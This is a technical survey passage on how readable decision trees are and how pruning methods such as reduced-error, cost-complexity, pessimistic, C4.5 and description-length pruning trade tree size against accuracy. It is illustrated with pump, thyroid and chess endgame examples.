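Asking people for their opinions is the easiest way to collect evidence, but people can be wrong about how well they understand. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. The participants read explanations of a predicted risk of heart disease, drawn from trees with 6 to 10 leaves. Some explanations gave only the path for one patient. Others listed every path in the tree that led to "high risk" and then identified the one that applied.

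Participants then ticked the patient characteristics that they thought mattered to the model. The error is the share of characteristics they got wrong.

| Explanation | Self-rated understanding (0 to 1) | Error (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One patient, easy | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| One patient, hard | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Whole tree, easy | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Whole tree, hard | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The ratings differed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. The number of errors varied widely, and the explanation with the highest rating had the most. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers, 38 of the 49 were in groups that rated the whole-tree explanations best.

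The errors may overstate how badly people understood the whole tree. For a single patient, the correct answer was the attributes on one path, but for the whole tree it was every attribute in the tree. Someone who understood why the patient was at high risk, and ticked only the attributes that explained it, would have scored badly on the whole tree. Much of the confusion also came from similar-sounding cholesterol measurements and sentences with "even if". But within each type of explanation, where the scoring was the same, the hard explanations caused more errors than the easy ones, and participants' ratings did not reflect this.

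Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find that people's preferences among explanations can differ from their performance with them. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), 30 participants liked explanations in ordinary language better than trees and used them faster, but made significantly more mistakes in a row with them. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested an equation and three simplified rules for financial decisions. Between 92% and 100% of answers were correct for every format, so performance gave little reason to choose among them, but preferences varied by profession. Finance and risk staff chose the "directional rule" in 57% of assessments, while AI researchers chose rules based on points in 72%.

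People who read a model correctly may still make bad decisions with it. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented the same model in two logically equivalent forms, as logical conditions and as a score. People relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it.

Newer work adds less on the shape of trees, so the evidence that question depth matters more than total size still comes mainly from the 2016 survey. *ReShap* measured time, accuracy and trust among 50 people who traced a tree by hand, but they all used the same tree, so the study cannot show whether a smaller one would have been easier. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) supports the older finding that tasks differ in difficulty. Its 271 participants found it harder to say what would change a recommendation than to predict one or spot an error. However,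 the recommendations were for groups of people and did not come from trees.

### When a tree is too small

A program that only minimises a count will produce a useless tree. In the pump example, 83 of the 100 pumps can keep running, so a tree with the single leaf "run" is right 83% of the time. It has no tests or attributes, and its depth and average path length are both zero. No tree could be simpler by these measures, but the engineer learns nothing from it about why a pump should stop.

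A less extreme tree can have the same fault. If the engineer keeps only the test for vibration above 7 mm/s, the tree has two leaves and classifies 98 pumps correctly. It misses the two that are hot and vibrate at 5 to 7 mm/s. If she already knew that violent vibration is dangerous, she could have learned only about those two pumps from tree A.

Readers may also distrust a tree that seems too simple for its subject. Piltaver and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Tapio Elomaa for the view that people resist very simple explanations of complex relationships. The preference for whole-tree explanations in the heart disease study fits this view, although those participants chose between a full and a partial explanation, not between a large and a small tree.

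*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, 2024) looked for the right tree size by experiment. The researchers used trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. The trees needed enough rules to convey the useful knowledge, but not so many that they overloaded the learner. The researchers found that characteristics of a tree were correlated with how well people understood it, and trained a model to predict how well people would understand new trees. When they used the model to choose trees for a second subject, Crohn's disease, people understood and classified significantly better. This approach doesn't assume that smaller trees are better, but it requires a round of experiments before it can choose a tree.

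### Choosing a measure for the task

Someone who has to produce a tree usually cannot run such experiments first, and has to decide which count to limit. The evidence supports different choices for different tasks:

| What the reader has to do | What to limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Classify cases by hand | Average path length, weighted by the cases the reader will meet | Question depth had the strongest effect on time |
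| Explain one decision | Different attributes on the path | Reasoning about repeated tests, not an experiment |
| Say what would change a decision | Depth of the leaves involved, including those of the other class | Question depth again, though clicking inflated the times |
| Check a general claim | Number of leaves | The size of the tree mattered more when people had to read more of it |
| Spot a mistake | Number of leaves, with tests the reader already understands | Inferred from the search for unusual properties and the effect of meaningful names |

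Limiting a tree's depth is a common substitute for all of these. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its trees so that a person can inspect the whole model and work out its answer by hand. The cap ensures that no case needs too many tests, which matters if the reader has little time. But it would rule out tree A in favour of tree B, even though most pumps need only one test in tree A.

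The analyst should set a minimum accuracy alongside whichever count she chooses, including for rare cases that matter, because otherwise the smallest tree will always score best. She should also test the tree on a few readers. Bibal and colleagues cite a finding from research on software design that five users are enough to reveal 85% of usability problems. Those five should resemble the people who will use the tree, since data-mining experts in the 2016 survey found the unusual property 89% of the time and students only 64%.

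A technician who checks every pump daily should get tree A, because it takes an average of 1.5 tests per pump. A safety reviewer who must approve every rule has one fewer to read in tree B, but needs to know about bearings and oil as well as temperature.

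## Pruning branches that the data do not support

The engineer's pump trees had only four and five leaves. Trees grown from real records are usually much larger, and many of their lower tests fit chance patterns in the training set, like the test on referral source in Quinlan's thyroid tree. When a program prunes such a branch, it replaces the branch with a leaf that predicts the most common class among the training cases that reach it. The program can do this without an expert's help, using only counts of cases and errors.

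Most pruning methods aim to reduce error on new cases. They also make trees smaller, and researchers have generally assumed that smaller trees are easier to understand. Frank (2000), for instance, wrote in *Pruning Decision Trees and Lists* that a model's size directly affects how easy it is to interpret. The experiments with readers only partly support this, since question depth mattered as well as the number of leaves.

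### Stopping early or cutting back

A program can also keep a tree small by never growing some of its branches. *A Comparative Analysis of Methods for Pruning Decision Trees* (Esposito, Malerba and Semeraro, 1997) lists the usual rules, which stop growth at a node when too few cases remain, when a chi-square test finds no significant link between an attribute and the class, or when even the best split scores too low. Requiring a minimum number of cases prevents the tree from representing genuine but rare exceptions. The chi-square rule has much the same effect, because small groups seldom give significant results.

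A program that stops splitting when every test scores low can miss even a perfect pattern. Esposito and colleagues showed this with eight cases that have two numerical attributes, X₁ and X₂. The cases (2, 2), (3, 3), (−2, −2) and (−3, −3) are positive, and (−2, 2), (−3, 3), (2, −2) and (3, −3) are negative. Any threshold on either attribute produces two groups that are each half positive and half negative. Every test therefore has an information gain of zero, and the program stops with a single leaf that is wrong half the time. Yet a tree with three tests classifies all eight cases correctly. It tests whether X₁ is negative and then, on each branch, whether X₂ is negative. Similarly, in chess, whether the white king stands next to the rook matters only if the black king is close enough to capture the rook.

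CART and C4.5 avoid the problem by growing the whole tree first and cutting it back afterwards. In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) gave the same reason for growing an overly large tree: it often reveals how attributes work together. Growing the whole tree doesn't always reveal this. In the eight-case example, all the first tests tie, so the program may choose thresholds that don't lead to useful splits, and pruning the whole tree to one leaf is then best.

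### Two branches to prune

The main methods differ in how they decide that a branch is not worth keeping. Suppose a program has grown a tree from 1,000 training cases, using only tests with two outcomes, and is considering two of its branches:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases that reach it | 100 | 60 |
| Leaves | 4 | 2 |
| Training errors if kept | 3 | 8 |
| Training errors as a leaf | 12 | 10 |
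| Errors on held-out cases if kept | 7 | 6 |
| Errors on held-out cases as a leaf | 9 | 5 |

A branch never makes more errors on the training data than the leaf that would replace it, so training error alone cannot justify pruning the branch. Every pruning method therefore needs an additional criterion.

### Reduced-error pruning

Quinlan's reduced-error pruning uses held-out cases, which played no part in growing the tree.

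1. Set some cases aside and grow the full tree from the rest.
2. Starting at the bottom, count the held-out errors that each branch makes and the errors that a leaf in its place would make.
3. Replace the branch if the leaf makes no more errors than the branch.
4. Continue upwards until any further cut would add errors.

Pruning replaces branch B with a leaf because this lowers the branch's errors on held-out data from 6 to 5, but it keeps branch A because a leaf there would raise the errors from 7 to 9.

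Esposito and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the smallest of the pruned trees that are most accurate on the held-out cases. The proof relies on a tree's total errors being the sum of the errors in its separate branches, so the best choice within each branch is also best for the whole tree. The method is fast because it visits each node once.

The weakness of reduced-error pruning is that it ignores the training cases when it decides what to cut. If no held-out case reaches a branch, the branch and the leaf that would replace it both make zero errors, so the method removes the branch, however many training cases supported it. A doctor could lose the path for a rare disease this way. The problem is worst when the held-out set is much smaller than the training set.

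### Cost-complexity pruning

The CART method ranks branches by how much each of their leaves reduces the training error. For a node t with a branch of L leaves below it,

α = (R(leaf) − R(branch)) / (L − 1)

where R is the number of training errors at that point in the tree, as a share of all training cases. Cutting the branch removes L − 1 leaves, so α is the rise in the error rate for each leaf removed. For A it is (0.012 − 0.003)/3 = 0.003, and for B it is (0.010 − 0.008)/1 = 0.002. B therefore goes first.

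1. Calculate α for every branch and cut the one with the lowest value.
2. Recalculate and cut again until only one leaf remains. This produces a sequence of smaller and smaller trees.
3. Estimate the error of each tree in the sequence on new cases and choose one.

For the last step, the program can use held-out cases or cross-validation. In ten-fold cross-validation, it divides the training cases into ten parts and grows ten extra trees, each without a different part. It prunes each extra tree to the same value of α and counts the errors on the part left out. If A is the next branch to be pruned after B, the tree without B corresponds to values of α between 0.002 and 0.003, so CART prunes the extra trees at √(0.002 × 0.003) ≈ 0.00245. The average error of the extra trees is the estimate for the tree without B. Esposito and colleagues objected that theory does not guarantee that trees grown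 from different cases have the same true error when they share a value of α.

The size of the tree with the lowest estimated error can vary a lot between samples, so Breiman and colleagues proposed choosing the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. For an error rate e measured on N separate cases, the standard error is √(e(1 − e)/N). If the best tree has an error of 10% on 400 cases, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the analyst chooses the smallest tree with an error of 11.5% or less. This one-standard-error rule gives up a little measured accuracy for a smaller tree, though it was meant to make the choice of tree more stable, not to make the tree easier to understand.

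### Pessimistic pruning

Holding cases back is wasteful when there are few of them. Quinlan's pessimistic pruning uses only the training cases, and adds half an error per leaf because training errors understate the errors on new cases. If the n cases at a node produce e errors as a leaf, and E errors when a branch with L leaves stays in place, the corrected counts are

leaf: e + 1/2

branch: E′ = E + L/2

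The program cuts the branch if the leaf's count is no more than E′ plus its standard error, √(E′(n − E′)/n).

A leaf in place of branch A would have 12.5 errors. The branch has 3 + 4/2 = 5, with a standard error of √(5 × 95/100) = 2.18. Since 12.5 is more than 5 + 2.18 = 7.18, the program keeps A. A leaf in place of branch B would have 10.5 errors, and the branch has 8 + 2/2 = 9, with a standard error of √(9 × 51/60) = 2.77. Since 10.5 is less than 9 + 2.77 = 11.77, the program prunes B. The method is very fast because the program works from the top down and skips everything below a branch it has pruned.

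Esposito and colleagues found no theoretical justification for the half error. Statisticians use such a correction to approximate one distribution by another, not to raise error estimates that are too low. In practice it penalizes branches for their size, which may suit some problems and not others. A branch with L leaves and no training errors is kept only if it prevents more than roughly (L + √(2L))/2 errors. That threshold is two errors for two leaves and six for eight.

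### Error-based pruning in C4.5

C4.5 uses a different correction. It treats the n training cases at a leaf as a random sample and asks how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The upper limit U is the rate at which e or fewer errors would occur with only a chosen probability CF:

P(X ≤ e) = CF, where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and error rate U

The predicted number of errors at the leaf is n × U, and the prediction for a branch is the sum over its leaves. The program works up from the bottom of the tree and compares three options at each node: keeping the branch, replacing it with a leaf, or replacing it with one of the branches below it.

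In Quinlan's thyroid tree, the test on referral source puts one patient in one leaf and two in another. With a CF of 25%, the predicted errors are 1 × 0.75 for the first leaf and 2 × 0.5 for the second, or 1.75 in total. A single leaf with one error among three patients would have 2.02 predicted errors, so pruning by this formula keeps the test that an endocrinologist would object to. Pessimistic pruning would remove it, because the single leaf's estimated 1.5 errors are fewer than 1.82, the sum of the branch's estimated 1 error and its standard error of 0.82.

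Quinlan described the C4.5 estimate as far more pessimistic than the older one, but Esposito and colleagues concluded the opposite from their experiments. The estimate raises the expected error of the replacement leaf as well as that of the branch's leaves, so much of its effect cancels out. They also questioned the estimate's statistical basis, because the program builds the tree to fit the cases, so the cases at a leaf are not a random sample.

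### Pruning by description length

Quinlan and Rivest treated pruning as a communication problem. Two people have the same table of cases, but one copy lacks the column of classes. The person with the full table wants to send the missing column in as few bits as possible. She can send a tree, which gives a default class for each leaf, and then list the exceptions. The best tree is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed for the tree and its exceptions. A test belongs in the tree only if it saves more bits in the list of exceptions than are needed to describe the test.

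For a leaf with n cases and k exceptions, listing the exceptions takes

log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits

where b is the largest number of exceptions possible, about n/2 with two classes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. The first term states how many exceptions there are, and the second states which cases they are.

Suppose that A's four leaves hold 25 cases each, with all three errors in one leaf, and that B's two leaves hold 30 cases each, including four errors each. Listing A's exceptions takes 55.6 bits if A is replaced by a single leaf and 26.4 if it is kept as a branch, so the branch saves about 29 bits. B's exceptions take 41.1 bits as a single leaf and 37.5 as a branch, a saving of less than 4 bits. If each test takes 7 bits to describe, A's three tests take 21 bits, fewer than they save, and are worth keeping. B's one test takes more bits than it saves,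 so it is not worth keeping.

The tree size selected by the minimum description length principle depends on the code someone chooses, so the principle does not fully remove the usual "fudge factors" that Jorma Rissanen, who developed it, had hoped to eliminate. Quinlan and Rivest pointed out that an inefficient code for trees leads to trees that are too small, while an inefficient code for exceptions leads to trees that are too large. An analyst can also favour smaller trees by giving the code length of the tree more weight than that of the exceptions.

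Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal (1995), in *MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning*, applied the idea in a fast bottom-up procedure. At each node, their program compares the number of bits needed to encode a leaf and its prediction errors with the number needed to encode the test plus the totals already calculated for the branches below. If the leaf needs no more bits, the program deletes the branches.

Some less common methods have a setting for a person to choose. Minimum-error pruning, introduced by Niblett and Bratko, combines the class frequencies at a node with those in the whole training set. In a later version, a number m controls the weight of the overall frequencies, and a higher m generally gives a smaller tree. Cestnik and Bratko suggested that a domain expert choose m according to how unreliable the data are, or look through the trees that different values produce. Esposito and colleagues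 had no expert available and chose m with held-out cases. Critical-value pruning cuts a branch when none of its tests scores above a threshold. Esposito and colleagues found that a test deep in the tree can get the maximum score by separating a handful of cases perfectly. The only options are then to keep the whole tree or cut everything, and on two data sets the method pruned nothing.

### Why the comparisons disagree

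Quinlan made the first comparison of these pruning methods in his memo on simplifying trees, published in a journal in 1987. He tested reduced-error pruning, cost-complexity pruning with the one-standard-error rule, pessimistic pruning and a method that rewrites the tree as rules. According to Esposito and colleagues, he grew trees from about 66% of the data and tested them on two further sets of 17% each. Reduced-error and cost-complexity pruning also used the first of those sets to decide what to cut, so they had access to more data than pessimistic pruning.

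Mingers (1989) compared pruning methods with four ways of scoring tests, and concluded that methods with a separate pruning set did better. Esposito and colleagues found the same imbalance in his design. In their own experiments, every method had access to the same 70% of the data, and the other 30% was the test set. Methods that needed held-out cases grew their trees from 49% of the data and pruned them with 21%, while the rest used the full 70% for both. They tried nine variants of six methods on 15 data sets, for a total of 3,375 runs.

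When all methods had access to the same data, holding cases back for pruning showed no general advantage. Trees grown from the full 70% were usually more accurate before pruning, so methods that needed held-out cases usually started from a worse tree. This is compatible with the earlier results. An analyst with cases that would otherwise go unused can prune with them, as in the earlier designs, but holding cases back from a small training set may do more harm than good.

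Esposito and colleagues also measured whether each method cut too much or too little. As a benchmark, they used the best possible pruned tree, which they found by applying reduced-error pruning to the test set itself, something no one could do in real use. Unpruned trees were between 1.5 and more than 10 times as large as the benchmark trees. Error-based, minimum-error and critical-value pruning tended to leave trees too large. Reduced-error pruning and the one-standard-error rule tended to make them too small, and the one-standard-error rule with cross-validation lost accuracy most often. Error-based and pessimistic pruning improved accuracy on the same data sets, despite their different formulas.

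Pruning seldom reduced accuracy. The main exception was an artificial problem about faulty digits on an electronic display, which had little data relative to the complexity of the pattern. Pruning helped most where one class was much more common than the others. Esposito and colleagues suggested that on other problems it might improve only the "understandability" of the tree, but they counted leaves and did not ask anyone to read the trees.

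For a reader, the choice of method can matter far more than the error rates suggest. Mehta and colleagues pruned trees for seven data sets and reported the number of nodes, including leaves, and the error on new cases:

| Data set | Cost-complexity | C4.5 | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 5 nodes, 14.9% | 38 nodes, 15.5% | 54 nodes, 15.8% |
| Diabetes | 12 nodes, 25.4% | 66 nodes, 24.7% | 101 nodes, 27.0% |
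| DNA | 35 nodes, 8.6% | 65 nodes, 8.5% | 93 nodes, 9.1% |
| Vehicle | 50 nodes, 30.3% | 101 nodes, 29.2% | 125 nodes, 29.1% |
| Segment | 52 nodes, 5.2% | 71 nodes, 5.3% | 77 nodes, 5.2% |
| Satimage | 90 nodes, 15.3% | 245 nodes, 14.8% | 319 nodes, 15.1% |
| Letter | 1,200 nodes, 15.7% | 1,266 nodes, 15.7% | 1,459 nodes, 15.1% |

On the Australian data, cost-complexity pruning produced a tree of about five nodes, while pessimistic pruning produced one of 54. The smaller tree was slightly more accurate, but error rates alone gave little reason to prefer either. Cost-complexity pruning used cross-validation, however, which took nearly ten times as long as the other methods.

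Description-length pruning gave smaller trees than C4.5 and larger ones than cost-complexity pruning, and its error rate was always within one percentage point of the best method's. No method made the Letter tree readable. Mehta and colleagues chose a setting for description-length pruning, their own method, by comparing errors on these same data sets, which may have helped it a little.

### How hard it is to prune optimally

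Practical programs usually evaluate one branch at a time, so they might miss a better combination of cuts. *Optimal Decision Tree Pruning Revisited* (Harviainen, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to find the best combination. The problem is to decide whether removing exactly k tests from a given tree can leave at most t training errors.

How hard it is to find the best pruning depends on how the program may change the tree. If it can only replace branches with leaves, it can do so efficiently. An algorithm from 1996 does this in time that can grow with the square of the tree's size. Harviainen and colleagues found one that takes time proportional to (n + min(k², t²)) × s for n cases and a tree with s tests, which is faster when k or t is small.

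The problem becomes much harder if the program can also delete a test and move one of the branches below it up, which they call subtree raising. The five-leaf pump tree shows why someone might want this. Suppose that a program has replaced everything from the temperature test downwards with the leaf "run":

```
vibration below 3 mm/s?
  yes: run                         (70)
  no:  vibration above 7 mm/s?
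         yes: stop                 (15)
         no:  run                  (15, two of them wrongly)
```

The first test no longer serves any purpose. Raising the second test to the top removes the first and leaves a one-test tree that makes the same decisions. Replacing branches with leaves cannot remove the first test without also losing the second.

Harviainen and colleagues proved that optimal raising is NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Their proof starts with the problem of finding k points in a network such that no line joins any two of them. They build a tree with one test for each point and one training case for each line. The tree classifies a case correctly as long as it keeps the test for at least one of the line's two end points. A program that could find k tests to remove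 without causing errors would therefore also find k unjoined points, which is already known to be a hard problem.

With raising, a program that removes one test at a time can also miss a smaller tree that makes no errors. Harviainen and colleagues constructed trees in which removing k tests together causes no errors, but removing fewer always causes some.

These are worst cases. Finding the best solution is still feasible when each path tests few different attributes with few thresholds, and Harviainen and colleagues wrote a program for such trees. In a preliminary experiment on standard benchmark data, they found that the usual heuristics came close to the best possible trade-off between tests removed and errors added. If this holds more widely, a better search for branches to prune will do little to help when a pruned tree is still too large. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of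 Parameterized Local Search* (2025) describes an algorithm that can also alter the remaining tests. It finds the combination of changed thresholds, exchanged tests and pruned nodes that leaves the fewest errors, within a limit on the number of changes.

CART replaces branches with leaves, while C4.5, its successor C5.0 and the related program J48 can also raise branches. Catlett explained in *Overpruning Large Decision Trees* (1991) that C4.5 considers raising only the branch with the most training cases. In the pump tree, that branch is the leaf with 70 pumps, so C4.5 would not try raising the vibration test. Catlett found that trying every branch rarely reduced the error significantly, but he did not report whether it made the trees easier to read.

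### Trees keep growing with more data

Pruned trees can keep growing as training cases are added, even when the extra cases improve accuracy only slightly. Catlett tested this on ten noisy problems, including five thyroid disorders. For each problem he ran C4.5 with pruning twenty times on a full training set of 3,000 or 5,000 cases and on half of it. The larger sets gave more accurate trees on all ten problems, but the trees were also about 30% to 90% larger. For hyperthyroidism, the error fell only from 1.29% to 1.08%.

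Oates and Jensen, in *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997), found that trees often keep growing with more training data after accuracy has stopped improving. They tested five pruning methods on 19 data sets, increasing the number of training cases in steps of 5%. With error-based pruning, C4.5's default, accuracy levelled off before all the data had been used in 16 of the 19 data sets. In all 16, the tree kept growing, usually almost linearly with the number of cases. Adding no more cases once accuracy levelled off made trees 38% smaller on average and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

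Oates and Jensen's definition of levelling off may explain part of the disagreement about accuracy. They counted accuracy as level once it came within 1% of the accuracy of the tree grown from all the data. Six of Catlett's ten improvements were smaller than one percentage point, so they might not have counted under this definition. A gain that small can still matter to a doctor when the error rate is only about 1%, but whether it justifies a much larger tree depends on who has to read the tree.

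Catlett's results suggest that a better way to get a smaller tree is to grow it from all the training cases and then prune it further than the statistics require, rather than discard cases at random. The user of his program sets a maximum number of nodes. The program then repeatedly removes the part of the tree whose loss is estimated to raise the error least for its size, until the tree is within the limit. On all ten problems, trees pruned this way were more accurate than trees of the same size grown and pruned on a tenth of the data.

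Catlett wrote that even a perfectly pruned tree may be too large for people to understand. He took the need for a size limit from Michie's human window, but did not test what the limit should be. He also noted that size is only the easiest property to measure, and cited Shapiro's work as evidence that structure matters too.

### What error rates leave out

The pruning criterion can favour an uninformative tree. On a set of Swiss heart disease records, where one of the two classes made up only 6.5% of the cases, Esposito and colleagues found that unpruned trees made more errors than a single leaf that always predicted the more common class. Methods that pruned the tree to a single leaf significantly improved accuracy. This was reasonable, since the program had found no reliable pattern, but such a tree is as uninformative to a cardiologist as the single leaf "run" is to the engineer.

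Pruning can also remove the part of a tree that an expert most needs. In the five-leaf pump tree, 15 pumps reach the temperature test, and two of them have to stop. Pessimistic pruning adds half an error per leaf, so it counts 2.5 errors for a single leaf that lets all 15 run, and 1.5 for the branch, which has three leaves and no errors. Because 2.5 is less than 2.66, the branch's count plus its standard error of 1.16, the program cuts the branch, and the warning about hot pumps is lost. C4.5's formula, with CF at 25%, keeps the branch because it predicts 3.40 errors for the branch and 3.67 for the leaf. Neither calculation includes how much damage an overheated pump might do, or whether the engineer already knew about the danger.

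A test that every pruning method keeps can still make no sense to an expert. If one clinic refers sicker patients than the others, a test on referral source may predict thyroid disease in thousands of new cases. The data would then support keeping it, though an endocrinologist might prefer a slightly less accurate test on a hormone. Pruning cannot substitute the hormone test, because it can only keep or remove tests already in the tree.

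Statistical pruning also cannot separate useful from accidental branches in Shapiro's flat chess trees. ID3 adds a test only where won and drawn positions are still mixed, so replacing any branch with a leaf would make a correct tree misclassify at least one position.

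## Shortening a correct tree at a known cost in accuracy

Cutting a branch from one of Shapiro's flat trees deliberately introduces errors into a correct tree. This is justified only if the reader gains more from a shorter tree than she loses in accuracy. The errors are easy to count because the endgame database contains every position that the shortened tree could get wrong.

Bohanec and Bratko argued for this kind of deliberate approximation in *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees* (1994). Bohanec worked on software that helps people choose between options by several criteria, and its users had asked to see the stored decision rules at different levels of detail. They found the coarse versions useful for justifying a decision quickly, since the fine detail rarely affected the decision. Bohanec and Bratko also cited a remark by the programming theorist Donald Knuth, passed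 on by Michie, that a teacher who wants to get an idea across has to begin with "a lie".

They started with a tree that classifies every listed case correctly and looked for the pruned version with the fewest leaves that still met a given minimum accuracy. The only pruning allowed was replacing a branch with a leaf.

### Which chess positions are legal

Their example has three pieces on the board, a white king, a white rook and a black king, with White to move. The position is illegal if White is already attacking the black king. The full tree has 11 leaves, and the best pruned tree with five leaves looks like this, with the number of positions at each leaf:

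```
kings on the same or neighbouring squares?
  yes: illegal                              (30,976)
  no:  rook on the black king's file?
         yes: illegal                       (28,896, 560 of them wrongly)
         no:  rook on the black king's rank?
                yes: illegal                (25,284, 560 of them wrongly)
                no:  rook and white king on the same square?
                       yes: illegal         (2,940)
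                       no:  legal           (174,048)
```

There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to place the pieces, including impossible ones with two pieces on a square. The leaf counts give the accuracy of the best pruned tree at each size:

| Leaves | Positions classified wrongly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,976 | 66.82% |
| 2 | 56,000 | 78.64% |
| 3 | 28,224 | 89.23% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 98.45% |
| 5 | 1,120 | 99.57% |
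| 8 | 560 | 99.79% |
| 11 | 0 | 100% |

Growing the tree from one leaf to four adds almost 32 percentage points of accuracy, while growing it from five leaves to 11 adds less than half a point for twelve more nodes. *Building Decision Trees with Constraints* (Garofalakis, Hyun and colleagues, 2003) cites this example and describes such "diminishing returns" as common in real data.

The shorter tree helps a reader who wants the general idea, because it has five leaves instead of 11. It saves very little work for someone who classifies positions by hand, because few positions reached the deep tests, and the average path length falls only from 3.57 tests to 3.33. The full tree was also already fairly small and used tests that any player knows. The example shows that a cut can lose little accuracy, but it doesn't show that cutting would make a tree with obscure attributes, like Shapiro's, comprehensible.

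### Finding the best cuts

A complete tree with 64 leaves and two outcomes per test can be pruned in about 210 billion ways, too many for a program to try them all. Bohanec and Bratko instead used dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem first and reuses the answers. For every branch, their program builds a table listing the fewest errors possible at each size.

1. Start with the lowest tests. Each has two entries in its table: keep the test, at no cost, or replace it with a leaf and count the errors.
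2. At a test higher up, combine the tables of the branches below it. Try every pair of entries, add their leaves and add their errors.
3. For each total number of leaves, keep the combination with the fewest errors.
4. Add an entry for replacing the whole branch with a single leaf.
5. At the top of the tree, read off the smallest size that meets the required accuracy.

They illustrated this with a tree of 15 leaves and 18 cases. In one part of it, a test B leads to two branches, E and F. Each has three leaves, and replacing either with a single leaf causes one error. Combining their tables gives four possibilities:

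| | Keep F (3 leaves, 0 errors) | Cut F (1 leaf, 1 error) |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep E (3 leaves, 0 errors)** | 6 leaves, 0 errors | 4 leaves, 1 error |
| **Cut E (1 leaf, 1 error)** | 4 leaves, 1 error | 2 leaves, 2 errors |

Two combinations tie at four leaves, so the program keeps either one. Replacing B itself with a single leaf causes three errors. The finished table for B has 0 errors at six leaves, 1 at four, 2 at two and 3 at one.

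The neighbouring branch, C, has 0 errors at five leaves, 1 at four, 2 at three and 2 at one. To keep seven leaves across B and C, the program can take two from B and five from C (2 + 0 = 2 errors), four and three (1 + 2 = 3) or six and one (0 + 2 = 2). It records two errors for seven leaves and moves up the tree. It never has to reconsider B, because a cut there doesn't affect the errors in C.

The running time grows with the square of the number of leaves. Breiman and his co-authors mentioned in their 1984 book that an efficient algorithm for this existed, but didn't include it. Breiman told Bohanec and Bratko in 1990 that he had programmed one but had not developed it further.

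### Comparison with cutting one branch at a time

Bohanec and Bratko compared their program with three stepwise methods, which remove one branch after another and never put one back. The first is a greedy method that makes the cut that adds the fewest errors and, in a tie, removes the larger branch. The second is cost-complexity pruning as in CART, which skips some of the intermediate trees, and the third is a variant that keeps them all.

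The best sequence of trees is not always one that stepwise cutting can produce. In the 15-leaf example, the best 13-leaf tree lacks branch F, but the best 12-leaf tree has it back and lacks a different branch. If a user asks for at least 75% accuracy, which allows four errors in 18 cases, the methods give trees of different sizes:

| Method | Smallest tree with at least 75% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 6 leaves |
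| Greedy | 7 leaves |
| Cost-complexity, keeping every tree | 8 leaves |
| Cost-complexity, as in CART | 12 leaves |

The greedy method also finds a six-leaf tree, but with five errors. Every tree from cost-complexity pruning is the best of its size, but the method produces too few of them. The CART version goes straight from 12 leaves to four.

For the larger comparison, Bohanec and Bratko grew trees with ID3 and pruned them down to a single leaf with each of the four methods. Some of the data came from real decision problems, and they generated the rest at random, as sets of examples with two to five attributes and two to five classes. At the same loss of accuracy, the real data generally allowed significantly more shortening than the artificial data. This is encouraging but perhaps unsurprising, since random examples have no overall pattern for a short tree to capture. Many of the real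 examples were decision rules from the kind of software Bohanec worked on, and these may be more regular than a chess database. Bohanec and Bratko expected shorter trees to be more comprehensible where a small loss of accuracy allows a large reduction in size, but their experiments measured only size and accuracy.

### Later versions

Growing a huge tree and then discarding most of it wastes time. Garofalakis and colleagues let the user set a maximum size or a maximum error in advance, and their program applies the limit while the tree is growing. At each unfinished leaf, it calculates the lowest error that further growth could achieve. For example, if a leaf holds two high-risk drivers, two low-risk drivers and one medium-risk driver, a single two-way test must leave at least one error, because two leaves can predict only two of the three classes. The program stops growing a leaf if no tree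 within the size limit could include that growth and beat the best tree found so far. This produces the same tree as full growth followed by optimal pruning, sometimes hundreds of times faster.

They expected users to choose limits below 200 nodes because they considered trees with more than 100 hard to interpret. They did not test this on readers, and Shapiro rated his flat trees for the rook endgame "poor" though these averaged just under 100 nodes. PyPI's *Building Decision Trees with Constraints* is sample code that applies their size limit to trees from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

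Optimal pruning may also help when the data are incomplete or contain errors. *A Dynamic Programming Based Pruning Method for Decision Trees* reports that its method classifies more accurately than cost-complexity pruning.

Harviainen and colleagues used dynamic programming to compute the whole curve of errors against tree size, allowing branches to be moved up as well as removed. Their program finished within 24 hours on 26 of 40 data sets. C4.5's pruned trees nearly always lay on the curve, but the three curves the researchers plotted show that C4.5 could have cut further without losing much accuracy. An analyst pruning a tree for a reader should therefore look at the whole curve rather than accept the default stopping point.

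The method has two limits. Harviainen and colleagues proved that finding the best cuts becomes NP-complete as soon as two trees vote on each case, so the tables are of little help with a collection of trees. The best pruned version of a badly grown tree may also still be poor because, as *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) points out about the work of Garofalakis and colleagues, it inherits the faults of the greedy procedure that chose the tests.

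### What the lost cases are

The five-leaf chess tree is 99.57% accurate, but its errors are systematic. It misclassifies all 1,120 legal positions in which the white king stands between the rook and the black king and blocks the attack, and it makes no other errors.

| Type of position | Number | Errors, four leaves | Errors, five leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kings on the same or neighbouring squares | 30,976 | 0 | 0 |
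| Rook on the black king's file or rank, not blocked | 53,060 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook's attack blocked by the white king | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Rook and white king on the same square, off the black king's lines | 2,940 | 2,940 | 0 |
| All others | 174,048 | 0 | 0 |

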